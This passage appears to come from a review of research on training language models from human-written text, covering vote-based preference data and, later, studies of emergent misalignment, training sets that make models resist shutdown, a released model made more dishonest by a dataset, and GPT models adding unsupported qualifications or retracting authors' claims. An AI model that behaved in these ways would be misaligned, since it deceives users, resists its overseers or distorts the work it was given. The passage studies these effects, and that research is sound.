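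Cho and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, with a language model as the judge. Ordinary preference training on the Reddit pairs made LLaMA worse. Its answers beat the untrained version's only 42% of the time on Reddit posts and 33% on a more general set of requests. Using the vote counts raised these figures to 52% and 55%. But another method, which ignores the counts and assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, reached 48% and 52%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from not trusting the labels completely, and less from knowing which labels to trust. With a smaller model, the counts made a difference of about one percentage point or less, which is within the margin of error.

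Wang and colleagues also found that the size of the vote gap added little information. They trained separate models on Stack Exchange pairs with different vote gaps. The model trained on gaps of 1 or 2 votes averaged 70.3% across five test scores, and the one trained on gaps of 11 or more averaged 70.7%.

### What a vote can mean

A reader of the cheesecake thread could upvote the reply about balance because it answered the question, and the one about halving the sugar because they do that too. Elsewhere on Reddit, people upvote jokes that made them laugh, or upvote a reply to thank someone for taking the time to write it. The site adds all these votes together, and a preference model receives only the two texts and a label for which one scored higher.

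Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, acknowledge that people upvote for various reasons and that an answer's position on the page can influence their votes. They still treat votes as a sign of usefulness, which earlier research generally supports, and point out that the forums' guidelines ask for helpful answers.

A score also depends on how many people saw the comment. Let $n$ be the number of readers who see it, $u$ the share of them who upvote it, and $d$ the share who downvote it. Leaving aside the automatic first point, its expected score is

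$$S = n(u - d)$$

Suppose 1,000 people see a comment posted in the first few minutes of a discussion, and it gets 20 more upvotes than downvotes, for a score of 20. Only 200 people see a comment posted that evening, and its score is 12. The evening comment's net upvotes per reader are three times as high (6% versus 2%), but a developer who goes by the scores would mark it as the worse of the two.

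### Correcting for a head start

Stanford Human Preferences deals with this problem by using posting times. *Predicting Helpful Responses* (Stevens, 2023) explains that the preferred comment in each pair was posted later than the other and still received more support. The pairs come from posts that ask a question or invite helpful replies, across 18 subject areas such as cooking and legal advice.

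The reasoning follows from the formula. If the later comment has the higher score, and no more people saw it, then a larger share of its readers must have approved of it. Where the earlier comment has the higher score, the reason could be its quality or its head start, so the researchers leave the pair out. (One of the selection rules on the Hugging Face page states the order the wrong way round, which would keep exactly the pairs that the method is meant to exclude.)

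The correction depends on the later comment having no more readers than the earlier one. This can fail because Reddit can sort a thread by score, and a late comment that rises to the top may then get more readers than the ones it overtook. The method also means that the preferred comment in every pair is the later one. Someone who comments later can read and correct the existing replies, or spend longer writing. A preference model may learn to reward these habits even where they don't make an answer more useful.

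### How one vote leads to another

Readers can usually see a comment's score before they vote. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested whether this changes how they vote, in an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. A high score followed by more upvotes does not by itself prove that the score influenced voters, because the comment may simply be good (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). The researchers therefore raised the initial ratings of some randomly chosen comments, lowered those of others, and left others unchanged for comparison.

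The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, MIT News reports. The next person to see a comment with an artificial positive rating was 32% more likely to upvote it. The effect accumulated, and these comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. They were also 30% more likely to end up with a very high rating.

Negative ratings had no such lasting effect. Some readers followed them and voted the comment down, but others voted it up in response, and the two reactions cancelled out. The researchers also checked whether the positive ratings had merely attracted more generous voters. Taylor writes that they found little evidence of this, and that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

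Herding can create a preference where there was none when a developer turns votes into pairs. If two comments would each have ended on 20 votes, and one gets a stray upvote at the start, the average effect would raise it to 25, and the dataset would record it as clearly preferred. Over millions of pairs, stray votes land on good and bad comments alike, so a model can average them out. The first real votes are less random because they come from whoever is around when a comment appears. If those people favour jokes or familiar opinions, later voters will magnify their taste.

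The researchers found herding in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, information technology, general news or light entertainment. If this holds on other sites, herding may affect votes on programming answers less than votes on political arguments. Duncan Watts, who had run earlier experiments on social influence, asked whether the bias towards positive ratings was peculiar to this site, and one experiment isn't enough to settle that.

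### Votes as practice for other judgments

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early project at the AI company Anthropic, used votes to prepare preference models for learning from much smaller sets of comparisons, which are expensive to collect. Votes were not the final standard. The preference models had up to 52 billion parameters and had already been through ordinary pretraining.

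The preparation used scores from Stack Exchange and Reddit, along with Wikipedia edits that editors had marked as vandalism and quickly reverted. A revert is a more specific judgment than an upvote. The editor wants to remove damage, so it is fairly clear which version is better and why. But a model trained on these reverts learns to recognise vandalism, and learns little about which of two paragraphs written in good faith is clearer.

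Askell and colleagues then trained the models on several other tasks, such as choosing between summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project, picking a sensible continuation of a passage, and making moral judgments. With 500 or 5,000 pairs from these tasks, large models did noticeably better if they had first been trained on the public data. Each of the three sources helped the largest model, as did a mixture of them.

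The models transferred better to the new tasks when the researchers converted the rankings in the practice data into separate good-or-bad labels. The gain was about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs. The researchers explain that a model has to unlearn one ranking before it can adopt a different one. A preference model that has learned exactly how Stack Exchange users rank answers has learned something specific to those users. A rougher idea of good and bad may conflict less often with what hired raters want.

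This advantage applied only to the preparation. When Askell and colleagues compared preference models with imitation models on the final tasks, preference models did much better on tasks that involved ranking, such as judging summaries, but hardly better on tasks with only two possible answers, such as whether a program passes its tests. Rankings can therefore contain useful information, even if it is hard to transfer from one community to another. Wang and colleagues later cited the result to support their own method, although they trained on which of two answers had more votes, which is closer to what Askell and colleagues call ranking.

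### Answers that voters never see

Rosset and colleagues measured how far votes alone would get a model. They collected 905,000 Stack Exchange questions, with 3.4 answers each on average, and required that at least one answer have 30% more upvotes than another. They then trained a small preference model, with about 220 million parameters, to score the more popular answer higher by a margin of

$$\lambda = \log_{10}\frac{v_+}{v_-}$$

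where $v_+$ and $v_-$ are the two vote counts. An answer with 100 votes should beat one with 10 by a full point, and an answer with 13 should beat it by 0.11.

They tested the model on pairs of answers from OpenAI's WebGPT project, where people had chosen the better one. The model agreed with their choice 51.1% of the time. Tossing a coin would give about 50%, and always picking the longer answer would have given 56.7%.

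The model was also poor at detecting when an answer belonged to a different question. In another test, it had to rank a question's real answers among about 40 taken from related questions. The score is 1 if the model ranks the best answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table gives the results as percentages, and its last column shows a second model that was also trained on pairs of relevant and irrelevant answers.

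| Source of the questions | Longest answer first | Votes alone | Votes and relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 15.0 | 31.2 | 64.3 |
| Explain Like I'm Five | 6.2 | 11.1 | 54.5 |
| Reddit's science forum | 7.7 | 14.8 | 53.2 |
| Reddit's history forum | 15.0 | 24.0 | 63.1 |

People rarely post irrelevant answers on forums, so voters rarely get the chance to reject them. The pairs in the voting data therefore compare answers that are at least roughly on topic, and a model can predict the winner from its style without using the question. More votes from the same forums wouldn't correct this, because the problem is which answers people post. Rosset and colleagues added irrelevant answers and favoured popular ones, which were difficult to spot because they were often as long and polished as the relevant answers.

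Adding relevance raised agreement with the WebGPT judges only to 55.7%, still below the result for length. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on votes, relevance and several kinds of machine-written pairs, reached 61.3%. The voting data contained no answers by language models, and Rosset and colleagues report that a model trained on votes alone gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people liked. The vote-only model's poor result on WebGPT may therefore be due as much to unfamiliar writing as to the voters' motives, and the model was also very small.

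### Fifteen million pairs

Wang and colleagues make the strongest case for votes. They first compared three forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table shows how often each model picked the better text in four kinds of test, and includes ArmoRM, an existing open preference model, for comparison.

| Trained on | Choices by chatbot users | Answers that can be checked | Judgments by GPT-4 | RewardBench |
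|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 59.5% | 77.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| ArmoRM | 60.2% | 64.3% | 72.3% | 89.8% |

Stack Exchange did better than the other forums in all four tests, and better than ArmoRM in two. Votes from all three sites therefore contain information about quality, but in very different amounts. Wang and colleagues attribute Stack Exchange's lead to its stricter quality control. Timing could also have contributed to Reddit's poor results, because their description of how they chose pairs mentions votes and accepted answers but not when people posted.

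More surprisingly, a model trained only on votes for answers on the mathematics board predicted chatbot users' choices as well as one trained on all of Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues conclude that general human preferences carry over from one subject to another. On this view, people who vote on a proof reward what readers want from any explanation, such as clear steps and an answer to the question asked.

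WorldPM trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using each pair once. The models became steadily better at rejecting answers that were well written but wrong, incomplete or off topic. Accuracy reached about 90% on two tests of this kind, so a model can learn to reject such answers without voters having marked them as bad. Rosset and colleagues' model may have failed partly because it was so small, although the two groups used different tests.

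The size of the model mattered more in tests with checkable answers. The smallest model didn't improve on any of the six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on two and got worse on harder ones, while the largest improved on all six.

### Long answers and personal taste

Stack Exchange voters tend to favour longer answers, and Wang and colleagues' models at first exaggerated this tendency. Early in training, a model picked the winning answer 82% of the time when it was the longer of the two, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter. As training continued, the models slowly learned the exceptions, and accuracy on the shorter winners kept rising while accuracy on the longer ones stayed about the same.

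The link between response length and the preference models' choices weakened with more data and larger models. The researchers also had the preference models choose the best of 256 responses from another model. With more training, the preference models chose shorter responses on average, and the largest chose shorter responses than the 7-billion-parameter model did. Length was therefore partly a shortcut, and a large enough model trained on enough votes relies on it less.

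The models did not improve with more votes on the more subjective tests, which used choices by chatbot users, ratings by trained annotators, and judgments by GPT-4. Length may explain some of this, since a model that stops rewarding longer answers will disagree with judges who like them. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one in most cases. But extra training data still brought no improvement, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open question. They suspect that Stack Exchange voters and the people or models behind these tests also disagree about other things.

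The test may sometimes mark the vote-trained model wrong when it is right. One question in the chatbot data asks whether $a + c$ must divide $b + d$ whenever $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. It needn't, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The chatbot user preferred a response that claimed to prove the statement. WorldPM scored the response with the counterexample higher, and the test counted this as an error.

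Votes were most useful as preparation for further training, as Askell and colleagues had found. Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, with and without an earlier stage of training on Stack Exchange votes. The earlier stage raised the model's accuracy at picking correct mathematical answers from 69.9% to 77.2%, and its agreement with chatbot users from 64.8% to 66.7%. With 800,000 comparisons, the gains were smaller, and the votes slightly lowered scores on some tests. In Qwen's internal training, the benefit ranged from 1.1 points for open-ended questions to 7.9 for code.

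### When a filter disagrees with the voters

Wang and colleagues also tried to clean the vote data by scoring each pair with an existing preference model and discarding pairs where the answer with fewer votes scored higher. For Quora, this raised the RewardBench result from 69.0% to 85.4%. For Stack Exchange, where the votes were better to begin with, the result rose only from 84.4% to 84.9%.

They then trained models on discarded Stack Exchange pairs. On RewardBench, these models were right 16% to 20% of the time, far worse than chance, so reversing their choices would have made them about as accurate as the other models. The researchers believe the discarded votes reflect genuine preferences that only appear to contradict the rest, and they argue against treating them as noise.

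The experiment can't establish that, because a model trained on pairs chosen for contradicting the filter will learn to contradict it even if the original votes were random. Some of the discarded votes could still reflect real preferences, such as for a joke or a short reply. To find out, researchers would need to ask people about a sample of the pairs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on the remaining pairs learns the filter's judgments along with the voters' preferences.

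### Cues that have nothing to do with quality

Spangher and colleagues instead try to identify the features that predict a judgment for the wrong reasons. They use CreativePreferences, their collection of 317 million found judgments. Only about 16 million of these are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes, and the rest come from totals such as a story's score. The 42 tasks cover three kinds of judgment: decisions by gatekeepers such as the chairs of a scientific conference, selections by experts such as prize juries, and votes or other responses from a community.

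They look for spurious cues in three ways:

- They check whether a cue reflects something outside the text, such as the time of day when someone posted it. One such check scrambles the words to see whether a model can still predict the outcome.
- They check whether a cue matters only because it goes along with something else. If horror prompts attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes, "I" will predict upvotes without making a story better.
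- They ask a language model whether a cue concerns the quality of the work or only how it was selected or presented.

To test the procedure, the researchers planted false cues. In one case, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others. The procedure detected all the planted cues. Real ones may be harder to find, because nobody knows in advance what they are.

When the researchers find a spurious cue, they delete it from the text if they can. If the cue is very common, they compare only texts that share it. For the remaining cues, they subtract the estimated effect from the model's score. They acknowledge that removing a cue such as length also changes the question, because the model then predicts which text people would prefer among texts of similar length.

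Pull requests show how much such cues can matter. Some GitHub projects accept nearly everything and others very little. In an early version of the analysis, a trained model appeared to predict acceptance fairly well, with an AUC of 0.749. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen accepted item above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing scores 0.5. But a project's acceptance rate alone scored 0.794. A new model scored only 0.584 on projects it hadn't seen, and the researchers withdrew the original result.

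### What written criteria leave out

Developers increasingly replace votes with written criteria, which a language model applies to each text. Spangher and colleagues estimate how much of people's preference is lost this way. For each task, they had language models propose criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud" for a story, and combined the most useful ones into a prediction. They compared this with a model trained directly on the texts and the judgments. The share of predictable preference that the criteria miss is

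$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{A_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

where each $A$ is an AUC score. For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for short fiction, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.79, so the criteria missed about 43%. Using more of them would hardly have helped. The score rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and the researchers estimate that it would level off at 0.668.

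Some of the gap came from spurious cues. Correcting for 70 of them lowered the full model's score by 0.05, which is two fifths of its lead over the criteria if the criteria's score stayed the same. The researchers estimate the missing share for this forum at 34% to 43%.

Across the collection, written criteria captured at least 85% of predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, though less in some individual tasks. In humour, fiction and peer review, they captured 61% to 85%. Votes and other community responses were the hardest judgments to put into words, and expert selections were the easiest. For scientific papers, the criteria captured 64% of what could be predicted about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. For experts' lists of the best stories, there was no measurable gap between what the criteria captured and what could be predicted.

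Spangher and colleagues suggest that large groups develop shared tastes that no member could fully describe. The gap tended to be larger where more people took part in a judgment, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. But this could also happen if larger groups of voters respond to more things that have little to do with quality, and the tests for spurious cues miss some of them. Luck alone couldn't produce the gap, because a model that reads only the text can't predict which comment got a stray early vote. A taste for certain topics or opinions could, and herding would strengthen its effect. The researchers tested several rival explanations, including timing and exposure, but don't claim to have shown that the gap consists of unspoken knowledge.

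Two people examined texts that the full model had rated much higher than the criteria did, and they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. Voters could reasonably reward these qualities, and so could someone using an assistant. On a mathematics forum, programs that check for correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, with scores of at most 0.55, while criteria such as a brief and clear argument scored about 0.65. This may be because most of the answers were correct, or because the programs were bad at checking proofs. But if clarity also separates the popular answers from the rest, that would help explain why Wang and colleagues' votes on mathematics were so useful for judging other kinds of writing.

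The direct comparison also favours learning from the judgments. Where people had chosen between several stories written for the same prompt, the full model picked a popular one 6 percentage points more often than the criteria did. Among machine-written stories, the criteria favoured rising action, a strong payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, ambiguity and a distinctive voice. A developer who trains only on the criteria could lose the qualities the full model favoured, although Spangher and colleagues have not yet trained a writing model to test this.

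## Whether models learn the purpose or only the wording

A model that predicts how Reddit users vote on stories may have learned what those readers enjoy, or only which words are common in popular stories. Similarly, when a model trained on TL;DRs ends a summary by asking what to do, it may have learned that summaries often end that way, or it may have learned to seek advice.

The weak claim is that models copy patterns that once served an author's purpose. The strong claim is that they acquire something like the purpose and apply it in situations the training text didn't cover. Suppose a developer trained a model on TL;DRs and then asked it for a product description. The description might contain a few Reddit phrases if only the weak claim is true, but if the strong claim is true, it might invite replies in words that no Reddit user had written. This would require only an internal state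 that tracks the purpose and affects what the model writes, like the one Andreas found in a network trained on a toy encyclopedia, and the model wouldn't have to want anything.

To support the weak claim, researchers have to find a pattern in both the targets and the output, and show that it fades from the output when they remove it from the targets. The experiment that deleted comparisons from radiology reports did this, but it couldn't separate wording from purpose. To test the strong claim, researchers have to train models on the same text with different apparent purposes, then ask questions that copied wording can't answer. If the models' answers differ, the wording of the targets can't be the reason.

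### What audits cannot establish

Dataset audits record what people wrote, and researchers then infer why. Šakota and colleagues judged Wikipedia edit summaries by the site's guidance, without asking the editors about their aims. Some editors insert ready-made summaries such as "Fixed typo", so the wording may reveal little about what they intended. The survey of 70 Stack Overflow users covered their aims but didn't connect them to particular answers.

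The audit of edit summaries was also small, and its two coders often disagreed about which summaries were vague or misleading. A larger sample would reduce sampling error, but it wouldn't settle what the editors intended.

Even a careful reader may not foresee what a model will learn from a dataset. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for small training sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour elsewhere, for example by making it resist being shut down. They found 6,575 such sets. Machine-learning researchers who read a selection of 64 identified the behaviour in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%. The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so people might do better with ordinary data.

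### The same code for two purposes

The best-known test that holds the text fixed is by Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The user hasn't asked for the flaw, and the assistant doesn't mention it. After this training, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

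Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but at least 50 for coherence. By this measure, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions, and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting, so the 6% is probably a better guide to how common the effect was.

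*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes two controls from the original experiment. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues proposed that a class gives the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code, whereas slipping in flaws unasked suggests malice.

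This is evidence for the strong claim, because the targets were identical and the test questions weren't about code. But the researchers had assembled the data for the experiment from machine-written code, so it wasn't found text, and no programmer had tried to harm anyone with it. The requests also made the purpose much plainer than it usually is in found text.

Another possible explanation for the control is that the model learned to misbehave only when someone mentions a class, which the test questions didn't do. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the classroom data. The copies gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the same questions were surrounded by text about preparing class materials. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025)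 reports a similar effect from adding the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity".

A model that had learned the teacher's purpose should be harmless when helping a teacher. In GPT-4.1, the stated purpose seems to have limited where the bad behaviour appeared but not fully prevented it. GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, gave misaligned answers to only 0.3% of the questions with classroom text, which fits the original explanation better.

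Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. The recipes contained no business advice to copy, so the model had learned something broader than their wording, but it applied what it learned only when the question had to do with the sea.

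### Replications and failures to replicate

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the main effect in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models, training each on secure and insecure code in two separate runs. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned from the insecure code in both runs. The effect usually appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before its other answers got worse. Models can therefore learn the text's most obvious pattern without the broader change. The experiment had no classroom control, so it can't show whether the purpose mattered.

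Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the classroom comparison with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and got mixed results. The first step of training on the unrequested insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder than the first step on the classroom version. But the difference was only about 7% of the push they had in common, and a first step on harmless chat pushed harder than either. After 375 steps, models trained on the unrequested code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the classroom version, so if anything the innocent purpose led to worse behaviour.

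*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. It also warns that the rates usually reported depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. Percentages from different experiments are therefore hard to compare, though comparisons within one experiment can still be informative.

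### A character, or something simpler

The most common explanation is that the training shifts the assistant towards a malicious character the model had already learned in pretraining. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a feature of GPT-4o's internal state that responds to text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. They also used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for bad advice and insecure code. The model had no human or synthetic answers to copy, but it still became misaligned and sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning.

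Nadaf's experiment also suggests that a model can represent a speaker separately from the speaker's words. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5 the same responses twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and used the differences in the model's internal state to find a pattern associated with the speaker. Blocking that pattern during training on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have kept the model from learning the harmful lesson at all.

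*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on harmful data also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. If so, some bad answers may come from the model confusing characters rather than from a consistent malicious character.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that no change of character is needed. They used the model's internal state before the harmful training to measure how similar each test question was to the training prompts. The trained model tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to the training prompts, with an average correlation of -0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into a Python function, reduced misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. These results could also help explain the classroom control,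 because the added explanation may have made the training prompts less like the test questions, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) propose instead that the damage comes from training a model to say things it still represents as false. They took 12 recent facts and made two training sets with the same false version of each. The instructions for one set were to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, while those for the other described a world in which it was true. The researchers then removed the instructions and trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on only the questions and answers.

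For 11 of the 12 facts, the set written under instructions to bluff made the model more misaligned than the other set did. Misalignment also rose with how strongly the model still represented the true fact after training, with a correlation of 0.96 if one outlier is excluded. As with found text, the purpose could affect the model only through the answers. But bluffing also changed the wording enough for a simple word-counting program to tell the two sets apart. Unlike the classroom control, the experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the purpose from the effect of the wording.

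### Tests on text that people wrote

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on human writing, including 6,000 functions with security flaws from public code, 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions, and 1,876 faulty or inappropriate questions and answers on other subjects. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but they also wrote a lot of nonsense. Among models that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The feature for morally questionable characters was not very active, and training on flawed data did little more harm than training on sound data from similar sources.

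This result is consistent with the strong claim. Programmers who leave a security flaw in public code have usually made a mistake, and people who give poor answers in mathematics are usually trying to give good ones. A model that infers the author's purpose should therefore find no malice to learn. But a model that ignores purposes could produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't show which claim is right. The researchers also don't rule out emergent misalignment from more clearly malicious human text.

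In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the internal features linked to misalignment. Many of these pages were about villains, domination or manipulation. The researchers paired each page with a suitable prompt, tidied the text while keeping its content and tone, and trained three models on 500 or 1,000 pages at a time. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, from a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

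Vetter and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers based on the same pages. Models trained on these gave misaligned answers up to 10.83% of the time, and the model with that highest rate gave incoherent answers only 5% of the time. In another model, Gemma 3, the misalignment rate fell from 10.42% to 3.96% when the researchers based the new text on randomly chosen pages, so the subject matter contributed to the effect. They can't tell whether the human text didn't have this effect because it wasn't written as answers to questions or because it lacked something typical of machine writing. A page describing a villain may also have been written to entertain, and its author needn't share the villain's aims.

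*The Moltbook Files* (2026) includes a test on 232,498 Reddit posts, as a comparison for posts by AI agents. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on the Reddit posts at three intensities. Its average alignment score was 93 out of 100 before training, and 93, 75 and 87 after the lightest, middle and heaviest training. The middle result has a margin of error of about 17 points, and coherence fell too. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also fell from 37% to about 21%. Training on Reddit text can therefore make a model less reliable, but the researchers didn't compare posts with different purposes, so the cause could be the posts' errors, style or unsuitability as assistant answers.

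The evidence for the weak claim is strong, especially where researchers removed a habit from the training text and the model largely stopped showing it. The evidence for the strong claim comes only from data built for experiments. In those experiments, a model can learn something that goes well beyond the wording, and what GPT-4o learned depended on the apparent reason for the text. Results from other models are less consistent. The strong claim is untested for found text, because none of these experiments kept the human writing the same and changed only its purpose. Researchers could do this by training two copies of a model on the same forum answers, with prompts that give different reasons for writing them, and then testing both copies on unrelated tasks.

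### Habits from later training

A model can also seem to have a purpose because of what its developer did after pretraining. Ye and colleagues cite a case in which a dataset Anthropic meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic discovered the problem only after releasing the model. Dishonesty in a finished model is therefore weak evidence about the people who wrote its pretraining text.

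Academic writing provides a more detailed example. Scientists often add qualifications because they expect reviewers to object, so a model trained on their papers might learn to do the same. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 77 paragraphs from 20 computer-science papers that predate ChatGPT. They asked each model to revise the paragraphs to hold up under peer review. Another model then counted qualifications that the original paragraph didn't support, such as a new warning that the results "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion.

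The table gives this count for paragraphs that analyse results. The last column covers all paragraphs and shows how often a model denied a claim the authors made.

| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 1,000 words | Authors' claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.4 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.4 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.0 | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4% |
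| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.4 | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.8 | 1.0% |

Liao and colleagues considered two explanations, that GPT models correct exaggerated claims and that they write for an imagined reviewer. Each fits part of the evidence. Two PhD students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. Of the 18 changes that both students called retractions, they agreed that 13 were justified and one was unnecessary. But of 60 added qualifications, mostly by GPT-6 Astra, they agreed that 36 gave a careful reader no new information.

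The number of unsupported qualifications GPT-6 Astra added also depended on the request. It added almost none when asked only to polish a paragraph, and the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. This looks like writing with a purpose, but the model may have been responding to any request to check the claims, rather than to a reviewer in particular. A request for scientific accuracy that didn't mention review produced about 80% as many qualifications as a request to make the paragraph hold up under review.

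Imitation of scientists probably doesn't explain the whole habit, because the original authors rarely added such qualifications and GPT-6 Astra added over 30 times as many. The habit is also strong in recent GPT models but nearly absent from Claude and DeepSeek, even though developers train on much of the same public text. OpenAI's later training is a plausible cause, but the models also differ in their pretraining data and in how much they reason before answering. Liao and colleagues say they can't tell which parts of training are responsible.

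They did find one way later training could encourage the habit. Two AI reviewers, scoring out of 10, rated paragraphs an average of 0.82 points lower after another model had removed the unsupported qualifications. Some of that drop may reflect other content lost in the cuts. But if a developer used similar scores as a reward, a model could learn to write defensively even if the scientists in its training data did not.

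## Ways to remove or control the author's purpose

Developers can try to remove an unwanted habit without knowing whether a model has learned an author's purpose or only the author's wording. They can remove the examples that show the habit, have a model rewrite them, label them so that the model being trained associates the habit with the label, or pay people for new text and judgments.

A model that imitates found text learns an average over kinds of author, weighted by how common each kind is. Filtering changes the weights, and rewriting changes the text. Labels give the model information about which kind of author it is imitating. Paying people to write text adds new authors, who have their own purposes.

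### Filtering out unsupported text

Many filters rely on entailment. One text entails another if a person who accepted the first would conclude that the second is true. "Ten jobs will go in one town and twenty in another" entails that thirty jobs will go, but not that the company is losing money. Developers train models to make this judgment, then use them to check whether each input entails its reference.

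*Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues, 2023) applied this to summaries of charts from the statistics site Statista. Of 50 human-written summaries, 20 contained information that wasn't in the chart. The researchers think writers can have good reasons to add such information, such as giving background, but a model that learns to do the same has to invent the background.

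They first gave the model more context, including the chart's title. Its summaries then stopped contradicting the charts, but 18 of 50 still contained outside information. Next they used an entailment model to score each sentence of the training summaries against the chart's data, and deleted the sentences that scored too low. After training on the rest, the model added outside information in only 4 of 50 summaries.

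They also tested the reverse, using a collection of chart summaries with no unsupported text. A model trained on these summaries added no outside information in 50 outputs. When the researchers inserted sentences generated by GPT-2 into the training summaries, the model added outside information in 27 of 50. The GPT-2 sentences were not meant to supply background, so unsupported text in the targets is enough to cause the fault, whatever the writer's purpose.

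The entailment filter left unsupported text in 31 of 100 summaries. It could only delete text, and 28% of the summaries from the model trained on the filtered data were one sentence long.

Guo and colleagues filtered whole article-summary pairs instead of sentences to build SummFC, a cleaned collection of news summaries. They scored each pair with three automatic checks of whether the article supports the summary, and dropped any pair in the bottom quarter on at least one check. This kept 53% to 58% of the pairs in each of three datasets. The table compares models trained on different selections from XSum, the collection of BBC introductions.

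| Training pairs | Support, by one of the checks | Informativeness | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 204,045 | 0.420 | 0.0732 | 21.8 |
| Random 58% | 0.413 | 0.0729 | 20.3 |
| Filtered 58% | 0.447 | 0.0738 | 21.5 |

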